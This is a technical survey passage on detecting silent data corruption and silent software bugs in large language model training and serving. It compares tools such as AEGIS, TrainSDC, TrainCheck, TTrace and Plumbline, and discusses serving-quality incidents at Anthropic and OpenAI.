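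ATTNChecker, which Liang and colleagues published in 2025, applies checksums to attention during language-model training. It detects and corrects extreme errors, which are easy to distinguish from rounding error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* points out that this leaves most of the model unprotected. *TrainSDC*, a paper by the developers of a competing method, later tested ATTNChecker on two small models with faults inside and outside attention, about half of them in the backward pass. ATTNChecker lengthened training by 7.65% on one model and 36.7% on the other. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, it reduced the largest rise in the first model's loss from 0.123 to 0.037, but the final model was no better than without protection.

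Ma and colleagues also had little success with checksums on their faulty nodes, possibly because the defects were outside the matrix circuits. Lei and colleagues have since made checksums much more sensitive in AEGIS, ByteDance's system for detecting corruption in live training jobs. AEGIS calculates its checksums from a matrix product's 32-bit values, before the GPU rounds them to bfloat16. In one test, the team injected errors as large as the typical difference between healthy 32-bit checksums. The 32-bit checksums caught 98% of these errors. Checksums of the rounded results caught none, and could detect errors only when they were about 10,000 times larger.

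AEGIS also has a cheap check for attention. For each token, attention calculates weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from other tokens. In the backward pass, the same weights redistribute gradients, so the total must stay the same. For example, if two tokens have weights (0.25, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.4) and incoming gradients of 4 and 10, the outgoing gradients are

0.25 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 and 0.75 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

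Both totals are 14. If a fault changes 0.75 to 0.85, the outgoing total becomes 14.4. But a fault that moves weight from one token to another, for instance by turning (0.25, 0.75) into (0.75, 0.25), leaves the total unchanged.

### Abnormal weight updates

Instead of checking individual operations, an operator can look for unusual behavior in the training run as a whole. The detector in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* tracks how much each step changes the weights. Let *R* be the root-mean-square size of the update in whichever group of weights changes most, and Δ*R* its difference from the previous step. The detector learns the average Δ*R*, written *μ*, early in training. It raises an alarm if

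Δ*R* > *μ*/(*α*√Δ*G*),

where Δ*G* is the rise in the overall size of the gradient and *α* sets the sensitivity. The study recommends *α* = 0.05. If Δ*G* is 4, the detector then responds when Δ*R* exceeds 10*μ*, and if Δ*G* is 100, it responds at 2*μ*. If the gradient has not grown at all, this rule cannot raise an alarm.

The detector also responds to an infinite or invalid gradient. Training programs usually shrink oversized gradients to a fixed maximum, but shrinking an infinite one multiplies every valid gradient by zero, so one faulty GPU in a data-parallel job could cancel a whole step's work on thousands of others.

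After an alarm, the program recomputes the step. The study tested this on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, injecting a fault into the backward pass about once every 100 steps. The faults raised the largest model's final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputation brought it back to 3.26. Detection increased the time per step by 0.6%, from 11.61 to 11.68 seconds. The fault-free runs produced no false alarms.

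These results come from a single GPU and from faults chosen for their strong effects. Subtler faults are harder to find this way. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them, on average 127 steps late, and monitoring the gradient's size caught 17%. *TrainSDC* also tested the weight-update detector and measured a slowdown of 11–12%, far above the original 0.6%, but did not explain the difference. The detector prevented more of the damage when each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers than when it corrupted ten.

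The study switched off fault injection while recomputing, so it did not test permanent faults. If the GPU produces the same error again, the second update matches the first, and the program treats the match as evidence of a false alarm. According to the study, most real faults should give a different result the second time, because the GPU may assign the work to other circuits. Recomputing on another GPU would be safer.

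### Errors that attention hides

*TrainSDC* found that some of the most damaging errors barely affect the loss at first. They occur when the model calculates attention weights. For each token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens it can refer to, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average those tokens' values.

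Suppose attention averages the values 2 and 3 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, giving 2.1. If an error in a key swaps the weights, it puts most of the weight on the wrong token, but the average becomes 2.9, which looks normal. If an error instead changes the value 3 to 3,000, the average jumps to 301.8, which looks suspicious.

The study trained two models with 124 million and 135 million weights and injected faults into one type of result at a time. At 1% of steps, it flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. Errors in values and feed-forward layers raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded. Errors in queries and keys caused only a small change at first but the largest difference in loss by the end of the experiment. The pattern also held in one of the models when faults were ten times rarer or affected a different layer. The experiments ended only about 800 to 950 steps after the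 first fault, so the study does not show how much of the damage would remain after a full training run.

The location of an error made much less difference in the backward pass, where the size of the affected gradients mattered more. A bfloat16 number stores an exponent, which sets its power of two, and flipping one exponent bit can change the number by a large factor. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, the stored exponent is 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth digit from 0 to 1 raises the exponent by 16 and makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. For a gradient of 2⁻⁵, the stored exponent is 122, or 01111010. Its fourth digit is already 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does far less harm.

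The study's protection method, also called TrainSDC, multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass to move gradients into a range where more bit flips shrink them. It then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the weight update to restore their correct size. The method limits the damage from flips but does not detect them, and some flips can still produce enormous numbers.

In the forward pass, TrainSDC calculates the queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results. Repeating every calculation would take much more compute, so elsewhere it only monitors how much attention and feed-forward layers change the typical size of the numbers passing through the model. It checks four layers and compares each GPU's values with the median of the others. If either check fails, TrainSDC discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

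The study tested this on six A100 GPUs, with a fault in nearly every step. Protection slowed training by 1.65% on Llama 3.2 1B and by 6.76% on Qwen3 0.6B. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the protected models ended with almost the same perplexity as models trained without faults, while the unprotected models' perplexity rose by 4.0 and 5.4. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training failed completely, but the protected models' perplexity rose by less than 0.2.

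TrainSDC caught every fault in the queries and keys. It caught 71% of all forward-pass faults on Llama and 63% on Qwen, but just over 40% when only ten numbers were wrong. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Many of the missed errors were in the attention scores and weights, which the model calculates immediately after the queries and keys. Averaging hides errors in these values.

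The study's comparison of the components suggests that the query and key check mattered less than its prominence implies. With ten wrong numbers per fault, that check alone reduced the rise in Llama's perplexity only from 4.04 to 4.00. Gradient scaling alone reduced it to 0.07, so errors in the backward pass must have caused most of the damage. But with 100,000 wrong numbers per fault, no component worked well on its own.

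TrainSDC considers only transient faults and, like the weight-update study, switched off fault injection when repeating a step. A permanent fault can corrupt both calculations of a key in the same way, so that their fingerprints match. The comparison between GPUs might still reveal a permanent fault elsewhere, but repeating the step on the same GPU would repeat the error.

### Finding the faulty GPU

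Repeating a step is enough after a transient fault, but a defective GPU will eventually corrupt another step, so the operator has to find and remove it. AEGIS finds defective GPUs by combining its checksums with comparisons of recomputed activations, much as SpareTrain does. If a checksum differs by more than expected from recent results, AEGIS saves the relevant part of the calculation. The same GPU repeats it later while waiting for other pipeline stages, and if the two results differ in even one bit, AEGIS reports that GPU as faulty.

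Lei and colleagues used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours of training, including jobs on about 10,000 GPUs. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. Other investigations found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. AEGIS calculated checksums for only a sample of operations, which limited the slowdown in training to 0.86%. With full checking, the slowdown was at most 2.6% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs.

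This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the rate that Meta reported for Llama 3. The hardware was different, but the higher rate is consistent with most corruption going unnoticed without such checks.

AEGIS also issues a warning when one GPU's checksum difference is far larger than those of GPUs doing the same work. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs that proved faulty, and six came from a single GPU with a suspected fault that offline tests could not reproduce. Three others came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and may have been false alarms.

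All the faults in the study were lasting defects, but none produced an error every time. (Lei and colleagues call them permanent; in the previous section's terms, they are intermittent.) The study may have found no faults that produce constant errors partly because of how AEGIS confirms a fault. It adds no communication between GPUs, so a suspect GPU has to repeat its own calculation. The defective GPU in the matrix example would fail the checksum, but it would pass the confirmation test because it would calculate 58 again. Zheng and colleagues did find GPUs at ByteDance that gave wrong results on every replay, although not necessarily the same wrong results.

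ByteDance's SDCHunter detects silent data corruption by comparing results from different GPUs. When a job crashes or its loss spikes without explanation, SDCHunter divides the data-parallel copies of the model into two halves and gives both the same data. ByteDance fixes the order of operations during training, which it says changes the time per step by less than 0.01%, so results from healthy halves should match bit for bit. SDCHunter compares short fingerprints of the data passing between pipeline stages. If two copies disagree and it is unclear which is wrong, it runs a third copy on spare machines to find out.

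The job can then resume on healthy machines while SDCHunter compares the suspicious group with a healthy one in detail. Checking the output of every operation makes training almost eight times slower, so SDCHunter does this only for the suspicious group. Detailed monitoring can also interfere with the search, as it did on two faulty GPUs by making errors less frequent.

SDCHunter has identified 40 faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it covered all known faulty GPUs in their evaluation, but this is weak evidence about faults nobody has found. It caught 91% of injected faults. Some of the 40 GPUs reportedly failed in as few as one in 100 million replays. SDCHunter's first stage normally replays fewer than 100 steps, so it would be unlikely to find such rare faults unless a "replay" is much smaller than a training step.

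| Method | Compares | Slowdown | False alarms | Largest test | Same error on every repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | Results with known answers | Hours out of service | Not given | 8 faulty machines | Caught if the test triggers it |
| SpareTrain | Two runs on one GPU | 3–14% | Not given | 32 GPUs | Missed |
| ATTNChecker | Checksums in attention | 7.65% and 36.7% in TrainSDC's tests | Not given | 6 GPUs in TrainSDC's tests | Often caught if extreme and in attention |
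| Weight-update detector | Update with previous updates | 0.6%; 11–12% in TrainSDC's tests | None in fault-free runs | 1 GPU; 6 in TrainSDC's tests | May raise an alarm, but recomputing hides it |
| TrainSDC | Repeated queries and keys; other GPUs | 1.65–6.76% | 1 in 1,628 steps | 6 GPUs | Missed in queries and keys |
| AEGIS | Checksums; repeated runs on one GPU | 0.86% | 3 possible | About 10,000 GPUs | May cause a warning, but not a confirmation |
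| SDCHunter | Same work on different GPUs | Under 4% during first-stage replay | Not given | 512 GPUs in overhead tests | Caught |

SDCHunter's main weakness is that it is triggered only by visible problems. In AEGIS's deployment, 15 of 18 incidents caused no visible problems, so SDCHunter alone would probably have missed most of them. An operator could use AEGIS to flag a suspicious calculation and then repeat it on a different GPU. ByteDance already uses SDCHunter together with other detection tools.

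Whether continuous checking is worthwhile depends on how much training it saves. A 0.86% slowdown over 35 million GPU-hours is about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 16,700 for each of the 18 incidents AEGIS found. That is 1.7 hours on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. If SpareTrain had found the same incidents, its 3–14% slowdown would have used 6 to 27 hours of the cluster's time per incident. Both systems could save more time than they use if operators would otherwise discover the corruption days later and discard all training since it occurred. But many corrupted runs still produce good models, and Lei and colleagues did not measure how many of the 15 silent incidents would have done lasting damage.

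## Software errors that leave training running

Comparing GPUs' results exposes a chip that calculates wrongly, but not a faulty program that every GPU runs correctly. In a silent software error, the hardware runs the code correctly and nothing crashes, but the code does not carry out the training its developers intended. The loss usually still falls, because the optimizer reduces whatever loss the faulty program calculates.

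Engineers can often tell a bug from a defective chip by repeating a suspicious step on another machine with the same software, data, parallel layout and order of operations. A wrong result caused by a bug should recur, while one caused by the chip should disappear. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) and Zheng and colleagues' work with SDCHunter both relied on the part of this test that identifies defective chips.

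The test can mislead because a bug that depends on the timing of two processes may not recur, and a faulty driver (the software that controls a device) may affect only one machine. Engineers therefore have to compare driver and library versions before they conclude that the chip is faulty.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code caused 32% of them, training frameworks another 32%, and hardware 12%. The team chose well-documented reports, so these figures exclude errors that nobody could explain.

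### Three documented errors

Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 A100 GPUs in 2022. Tensor parallelism split its large matrices across GPUs, but each GPU held a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model in a steady range. These copies had to stay identical.

A bug in the DeepSpeed library caused only the first GPU to clip, or shrink, oversized LayerNorm gradients. If clipping should reduce a gradient from 0.8 to 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, plain gradient descent changes a weight of 1 to 0.998 on the first GPU and to 0.992 on the others.

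The loss looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy. The mismatch mattered once someone merged the GPUs' pieces into a single checkpoint, which holds only one version of each LayerNorm weight. The developers noticed after 10 days, while investigating another error. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues estimate the repair time at four days in their conference slides and 12 days in their report. When the team reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

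Another kind of error multiplies a gradient by the number of GPUs in a group. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the training code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eight ranks each calculated part of a gradient, and an all-reduce added the parts to give the correct total, *g*. The program then ran a second all-reduce, which added the eight ranks' copies of *g* to give 8*g*.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, can hide errors in the scale of a gradient. It divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a constant error factor, such as eight, largely cancels. The inflated gradient can still trigger clipping, which shrinks the gradients of every other weight too. Scaling errors can be hard to find even when people know that something is wrong. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in Nvidia's Megatron-LM framework that took developers and users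 months of discussion to pinpoint.

In a case from Stack Overflow, the worker processes of a data loader all started from the same random seed and fetched identical data. With four such workers, the model sees each selected example four times and only a quarter as many distinct examples as intended. Averaging four identical gradients gives the same gradient, so no number looks abnormal.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

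Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors during training. It checks rules, called invariants, that a healthy run should never break. Frameworks change too quickly for people to write all these rules by hand, so TrainCheck learns them from runs of trusted programs such as official examples. These runs can be small, and all the invariants in the study came from runs of at most 100 steps on up to four GPUs.

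TrainCheck has five rule templates, such as "these two values are always equal" and "this function call always includes that event". It fills them in with values and functions from the recorded runs, tracks where each candidate rule held and where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates the passing cases from the failing ones.

For BLOOM, one candidate rule was that different GPUs hold equal weights. The rule holds for LayerNorm weights but not for the split matrices, and it failed 38 times for every time it held. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. Because the records label each weight as split or unsplit, TrainCheck can infer that unsplit weights must match across tensor-parallel ranks. If TrainCheck finds no condition that separates the cases where a rule holds from those where it fails, it drops the rule as a likely coincidence, which reduces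 false alarms.

TrainCheck does not use Python's built-in tracing, which slowed programs by a factor of 200 to 550. During a live job, it monitors only the functions and values needed to check its rules, and it compares short fingerprints of the weights instead of recording the weights.

The team tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors, and it caught 18, all within one step of the bug taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy or gradient size for unusual values caught two in total, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck caught the BLOOM bug one step after clipping began. It also found six new bugs, three of which developers have fixed. Six of the 20 errors came from the collection that had inspired the templates, which may have helped TrainCheck somewhat.

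The two errors TrainCheck missed were a job that stopped early because the program had miscounted its planned steps, and a corrupted checkpoint. TrainCheck tracks the model and the optimizer but not ordinary counters or a function's temporary values.

### Comparison with a single GPU

Checking that copies match would not catch the gradient of 8*g*, because all eight ranks have the same wrong value. A checker needs the correct gradient for comparison. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gets it from a smaller version of the model that runs on one GPU, without the code that divides work between GPUs.

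TTrace runs the single-GPU and distributed programs for one step each, with the same starting weights and data. Developers describe how the distributed program splits each array of numbers, and TTrace uses this description to reassemble the arrays. It then compares them with the single-GPU program's arrays after each part of the model.

Even when the distributed program is correct, its results differ slightly from those of the single-GPU program because of rounding. TTrace estimates the normal difference by rerunning the single-GPU program with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. It measures each difference relative to the size of the original array. A much larger difference in the distributed program indicates a bug.

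This works only if the model does not amplify rounding errors too much. In the backward pass, an error can grow by a factor of up to *C* per layer. After 100 layers, it can be 2.7 times as large if *C* is 1.01, but almost 14,000 times as large if *C* is 1.1. Jiang, Fu and colleagues assume that *C* is close to 1, and they measured no such rapid growth in models of up to 128 layers. They prove that layers amplify errors very little, but only for the forward pass of a newly initialized model.

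An early mistake can make all later results look wrong. TTrace locates the mistake by giving each part of the model the same inputs in both programs, so only the faulty part produces a wrong output.

TTrace caught 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, and three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. It found one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, whereas the loss would have taken 6 hours and 40 minutes of training to differ by 3%. In the plotted examples, a correct distributed program differed from the single-GPU one by about one rounding error, and buggy programs differed by about 100 times as much. A threshold between the two would cause few false alarms, though subtler bugs could fall below it.

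A test of one step on a small model misses bugs that appear only later in training or at full size. TTrace also supplies its own data, so it would not detect the data loader repeating examples.

Two systems from 2026 also compare runs. According to Wen and colleagues, nnTrace compares one distributed step with a trusted run, and OpGuard traces a production problem to the first operation whose result differs by even one bit from that in a comparable run.

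### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A test shows only that two programs agree on the inputs that someone tried. Suppose a layer multiplies the input (2, 3) by the matrix [[1, 4], [5, 2]]. A single GPU calculates

(2 × 1 + 3 × 5, 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) = (17, 14).

Suppose two GPUs split the multiplication of the input (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). GPU 0 multiplies 2 by the first row and gets (2, 8), while GPU 1 multiplies 3 by the second row and gets (15, 6). An all-reduce adds these and gives both GPUs (17, 14). If a bug removed the all-reduce, GPU 0 would be left with (2, 8). But a test with the input (2, 0) would not reveal the bug on GPU 0, because GPU 1's share would be (0, 0) and GPU 0 would already have the correct answer.

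Algebra covers all inputs at once. For an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) and a matrix [[*a*, *b*], [*c*, *d*]], the two GPUs together calculate

(*x*₁*a*, *x*₁*b*) + (*x*₂*c*, *x*₂*d*) = (*x*₁*a* + *x*₂*c*, *x*₁*b* + *x*₂*d*),

which is the single-GPU formula. The distributed program *g* is equivalent to the original program *f* if *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. With a second all-reduce, *g*(*x*) would be 2*f*(*x*), and the proof would fail.

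Lu and colleagues' TrainVerify does this for an entire training step, including the backward pass. It represents both programs as computation graphs, which list the operations and show how data flow between them. It then gives the formulas to Z3, a program that either finds values for which the formulas differ or proves that none exist.

The formulas for a full language model would be far too long to verify at once, so TrainVerify verifies one short stage at a time and shrinks the matrices. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a small matrix can stand in for a large one if it is big enough that the formula still includes additions. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small matrices also holds at full size.

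On a 32-core server, TrainVerify took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours for DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048 GPUs. The check runs before training, so it does not slow the job. TrainVerify also rejected all 14 faulty plans that its developers had recreated from known bugs, each within a minute.

Exact algebra avoids false alarms from rounding. However, developers sometimes approximate on purpose, for instance by limiting which servers a mixture-of-experts model can send a token to. The user has to tell TrainVerify about these approximations so that it can substitute the exact calculation.

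Other tools use rewriting rules to merge the equivalent parts of two graphs. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies this method to a matrix product on one device and its tensor-parallel version, and highlights any unmatched operations. Entangle (2026) also uses this method. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends equivalence checking to versions of a model written for different frameworks, and finds new rewriting rules during the proof.

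### Errors below the computation graph

A proof about the graph applies to the actual training run only if the underlying software executes the graph correctly. TrainVerify does not check the kernels, the communication libraries or the memory buffers that hold gradients. It also represents the optimizer as a simple local update, so it could miss a bug in the optimizer's code, such as BLOOM's.

Compilers can also introduce errors. In one of TrainCheck's 20 test cases, a program ran a step with only a forward pass, PyTorch's compiler failed to recompile the code afterwards, and the model stopped learning. A graph of the intended training step would have been correct, but TrainCheck caught the error because it monitors the running program.

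TrainVerify also needs a framework that supplies a suitable graph. It works with the nnScaler framework but not directly with Megatron-LM, which defines its parallel layout in code.

### Checking more than the training step

Wen and colleagues built Plumbline, which Amazon uses to check the training step and the stages around it. It compares the framework's text formatting with that of the model's official release, and it compares a saved checkpoint with the state a resumed run loads. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, with five models on three frameworks.

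| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text or the choice of tokens to learn from | 12 | 11 | The model did not learn to end its replies |
| Layers under certain parallel layouts or kernels | 14 | 6 | A gradient was eight times too large |
| Texts of particular lengths | 9 | 1 | A long text used up the GPUs' memory |
| Optimizer updates | 7 | 4 | Most weights did not change when they should have |
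| Resuming from a checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost its step count |
| Converting a checkpoint | 10 | 5 | The program swapped the rows and columns of some matrices |
| Starting or running on several nodes | 4 | 0 | The first step never finished |

At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed Plumbline's tests for stable training, including the run with the swapped rows and columns. That run's loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then fell steadily. The matrices were square, so the swap did not change their shape and no size check could catch the error.

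To check a training step, Plumbline compares its gradients with those from a separate implementation, usually the one published with the model. It allows a difference of up to four times the measured noise. In tests of three models, the largest difference in runs without a known defect was 3.44 times the noise, and the smallest in steps that failed because of a known defect was 4.35 times. This gap is much narrower than in TTrace's examples, so a slightly noisier model could trigger false alarms, and the check could miss a bug with a slightly smaller effect.

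### When the reference is wrong

All these methods depend on a reference, and *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains why no single reference works everywhere. The correct result depends on the function, its inputs and how the program uses the function, so each use needs its own test.

If TrainCheck had learned from runs that already contained the BLOOM bug, the LayerNorm weights in those runs would have differed between GPUs, and it would not have learned the rule that they must match. Similarly, TrainVerify accepts a distributed program that reproduces a mistake in the original program.

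One of Plumbline's optimizer problems shows how a single-GPU comparison can fail in the same way. The program stored weights in bfloat16, whose values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, and used a step size of 0.000005. Most updates were too small to reach the next value, so rounding cancelled them. In a sample of weights, 92% of those that should have changed stayed the same. A single-GPU run with the same settings would lose its updates too, so the two results would agree. TrainVerify would also miss the problem, because its algebra does not account for rounding.

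Running the same library on a different chip is not an independent enough check either. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. Plumbline's reference implementations usually come from the model's official release, but some frameworks run that same code, and Plumbline cannot detect a bug that the framework and the reference share. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no suitable reference implementation existed at the time of the tests, so Plumbline could not determine whether the model's layers were correct.

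## Checking that a served model behaves as intended

Engineers have to judge a served model by its answers because they have no loss curve that would reveal a problem. Computing the loss requires a correct next token to compare each prediction with, and none exists when a user asks a question.

Serving also differs from training in that it runs many independent replicas of the model rather than one synchronous job. A load balancer assigns each request to one replica and can send requests elsewhere if that replica crashes. But if a replica gives bad answers, the others keep working normally, and only the users whose requests reach it have any chance of noticing.

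Healthy replicas can also give different answers. A company may serve one model on several types of chip and with differently quantized weights. Without batch-invariant kernels, batch size can change an answer. Software releases are frequent, so last week's test result may no longer apply.

### Service metrics and fidelity

Operators watch the time to first token (how long a user waits for a reply to begin), the throughput in tokens per second, and the share of requests that end in an error. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a cloud platform whose load balancer also uses health probes (automatic checks of whether a server is working) to direct traffic. The paper recommends anomaly detection as well, to catch degradation that raises no error.

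A server can do well on all these measures while giving wrong answers. Fidelity means that, for every prompt, the served model gives each possible reply with the same probability as the intended model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) writes the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* as π(*y*|*x*; *φ*), where *φ* stands for settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Quantization and rounding usually prevent an exact match, so the operator has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

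A single reply rarely shows whether a served model behaves as intended. If the intended model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the served one answers "yes" 60% of the time, the intended model could have given either answer.

Many bugs in serving software don't cause a crash. In a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five serving programs, cited in *Beyond Microservices* (2026), more than 35% instead led to problems such as wrong output or a hang. *Ekka* (2026) describes a serving program that gave plausible but incorrect answers. Its developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found a mistake in its sliding-window attention, which lets each token refer only to recent ones. To speed up such searches, *Ekka* uses language-model agents to match up the intermediate results of two implementations and look for differences. TTrace makes a similar comparison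 for training.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips. It also offers the models through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

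| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 18, when the last service got the fix | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong settings on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not given |
| Compiler error on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 to September 12 | Not given |

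The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 then sent many more requests to those servers. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If requests were misrouted independently at a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 0.30). The requests were not independent, because the load balancer tended to return a user to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others got none.

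The wrong TPU settings occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The history of the compiler error goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when it was supposed to pick it. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programs for the chip, moved some operations to 32-bit numbers to save time, so different operations could produce different answers about which token was most probable. Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely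 wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, and tries each release on a small group of users first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints did not point to a single cause because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms.

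The company has since switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and tests each release for unexpected characters. It has developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and it promised to run evaluations continuously on the production system and build better tools for investigating user reports. The postmortem is unusually detailed, but it omits how much worse the affected answers were. Outsiders also cannot check the postmortem's statement that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

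### How many questions a test needs

Noise alone could hide a fault as rare as the early routing error. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers the score by at most 0.64 points, because a fifth of those answers would have been wrong anyway. For that drop to equal two standard errors, the test needs

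*n* = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.0064² ≈ 15,600 questions.

Even then, an alarm set at two standard errors would detect the fault only about half the time, because the measured drop is as likely to fall below the true drop as above it. Detecting the fault 80% of the time would take about 31,500 questions.

Putting the same questions to a trusted server and a suspect one takes fewer questions, because much of the noise cancels. In Xin and colleagues' mathematics test, 33 of 1,319 final answers (2.5%) changed with the load on the server, which gives a rough idea of how much noise remains. With that much noise, a drop of 0.64 percentage points reaches two standard errors after 4 × 0.025/0.0064² ≈ 2,400 questions. Testing each group of servers separately helps even more, because the faulty group's errors are not mixed with good answers from the rest.

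Anthropic missed the routing error at its peak either because most misrouted answers were only slightly worse or because its tests did not pass through the faulty load balancer. Sample size does not explain the miss. If misrouting had ruined 16% of answers, the score would have fallen by 12.8 points, and 1,000 questions sent through the production system during the peak hour would have been more than enough to detect the drop. Anthropic's plan to test the production system to catch such errors suggests that its earlier tests bypassed that system.

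### Later incidents

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming assistant Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than a single large one. OpenAI tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines. Tibo does not say whether their chips were defective or just did arithmetic differently. A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a set format, made some replies switch language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

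OpenAI also added a feedback command that let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the reply, and it moved its own staff to the same setup as its customers. The engineers removed more than 60 optional settings to narrow the search. They also compared the tokens that reached the model across months of software versions and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless.

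In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users complained again, but this time Anthropic found nothing wrong with the servers that ran the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the surrounding product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it on every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
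- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made Claude's programming worse. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Only the repeated deletion was a bug in the ordinary sense. The other two changes worked as intended but affected quality more than their developers expected. A test that compared the model's output with the correct distribution for each prompt it received would have passed throughout, because the prompts and settings had changed, not the model.

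Weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction to keep replies short, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a wide set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions, and has promised to gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

Other incidents are less well explained. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of a notice from OpenAI's status page, lists about 10.5 hours of incomplete or malformed replies on August 14 but gives no cause. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a subscriber found that data returned with each reply named a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini, instead of the requested GPT-5.6 Pro. The check required no statistics, but it worked only because OpenAI's software reported the substitution.

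### Corrupted hardware in serving

Defective chips can produce similar symptoms. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected hardware faults into three language models during inference and found that a fault could make a model drift into another language, as the software bugs at Anthropic and OpenAI did. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a stray foreign word whether to suspect the code or the chip.

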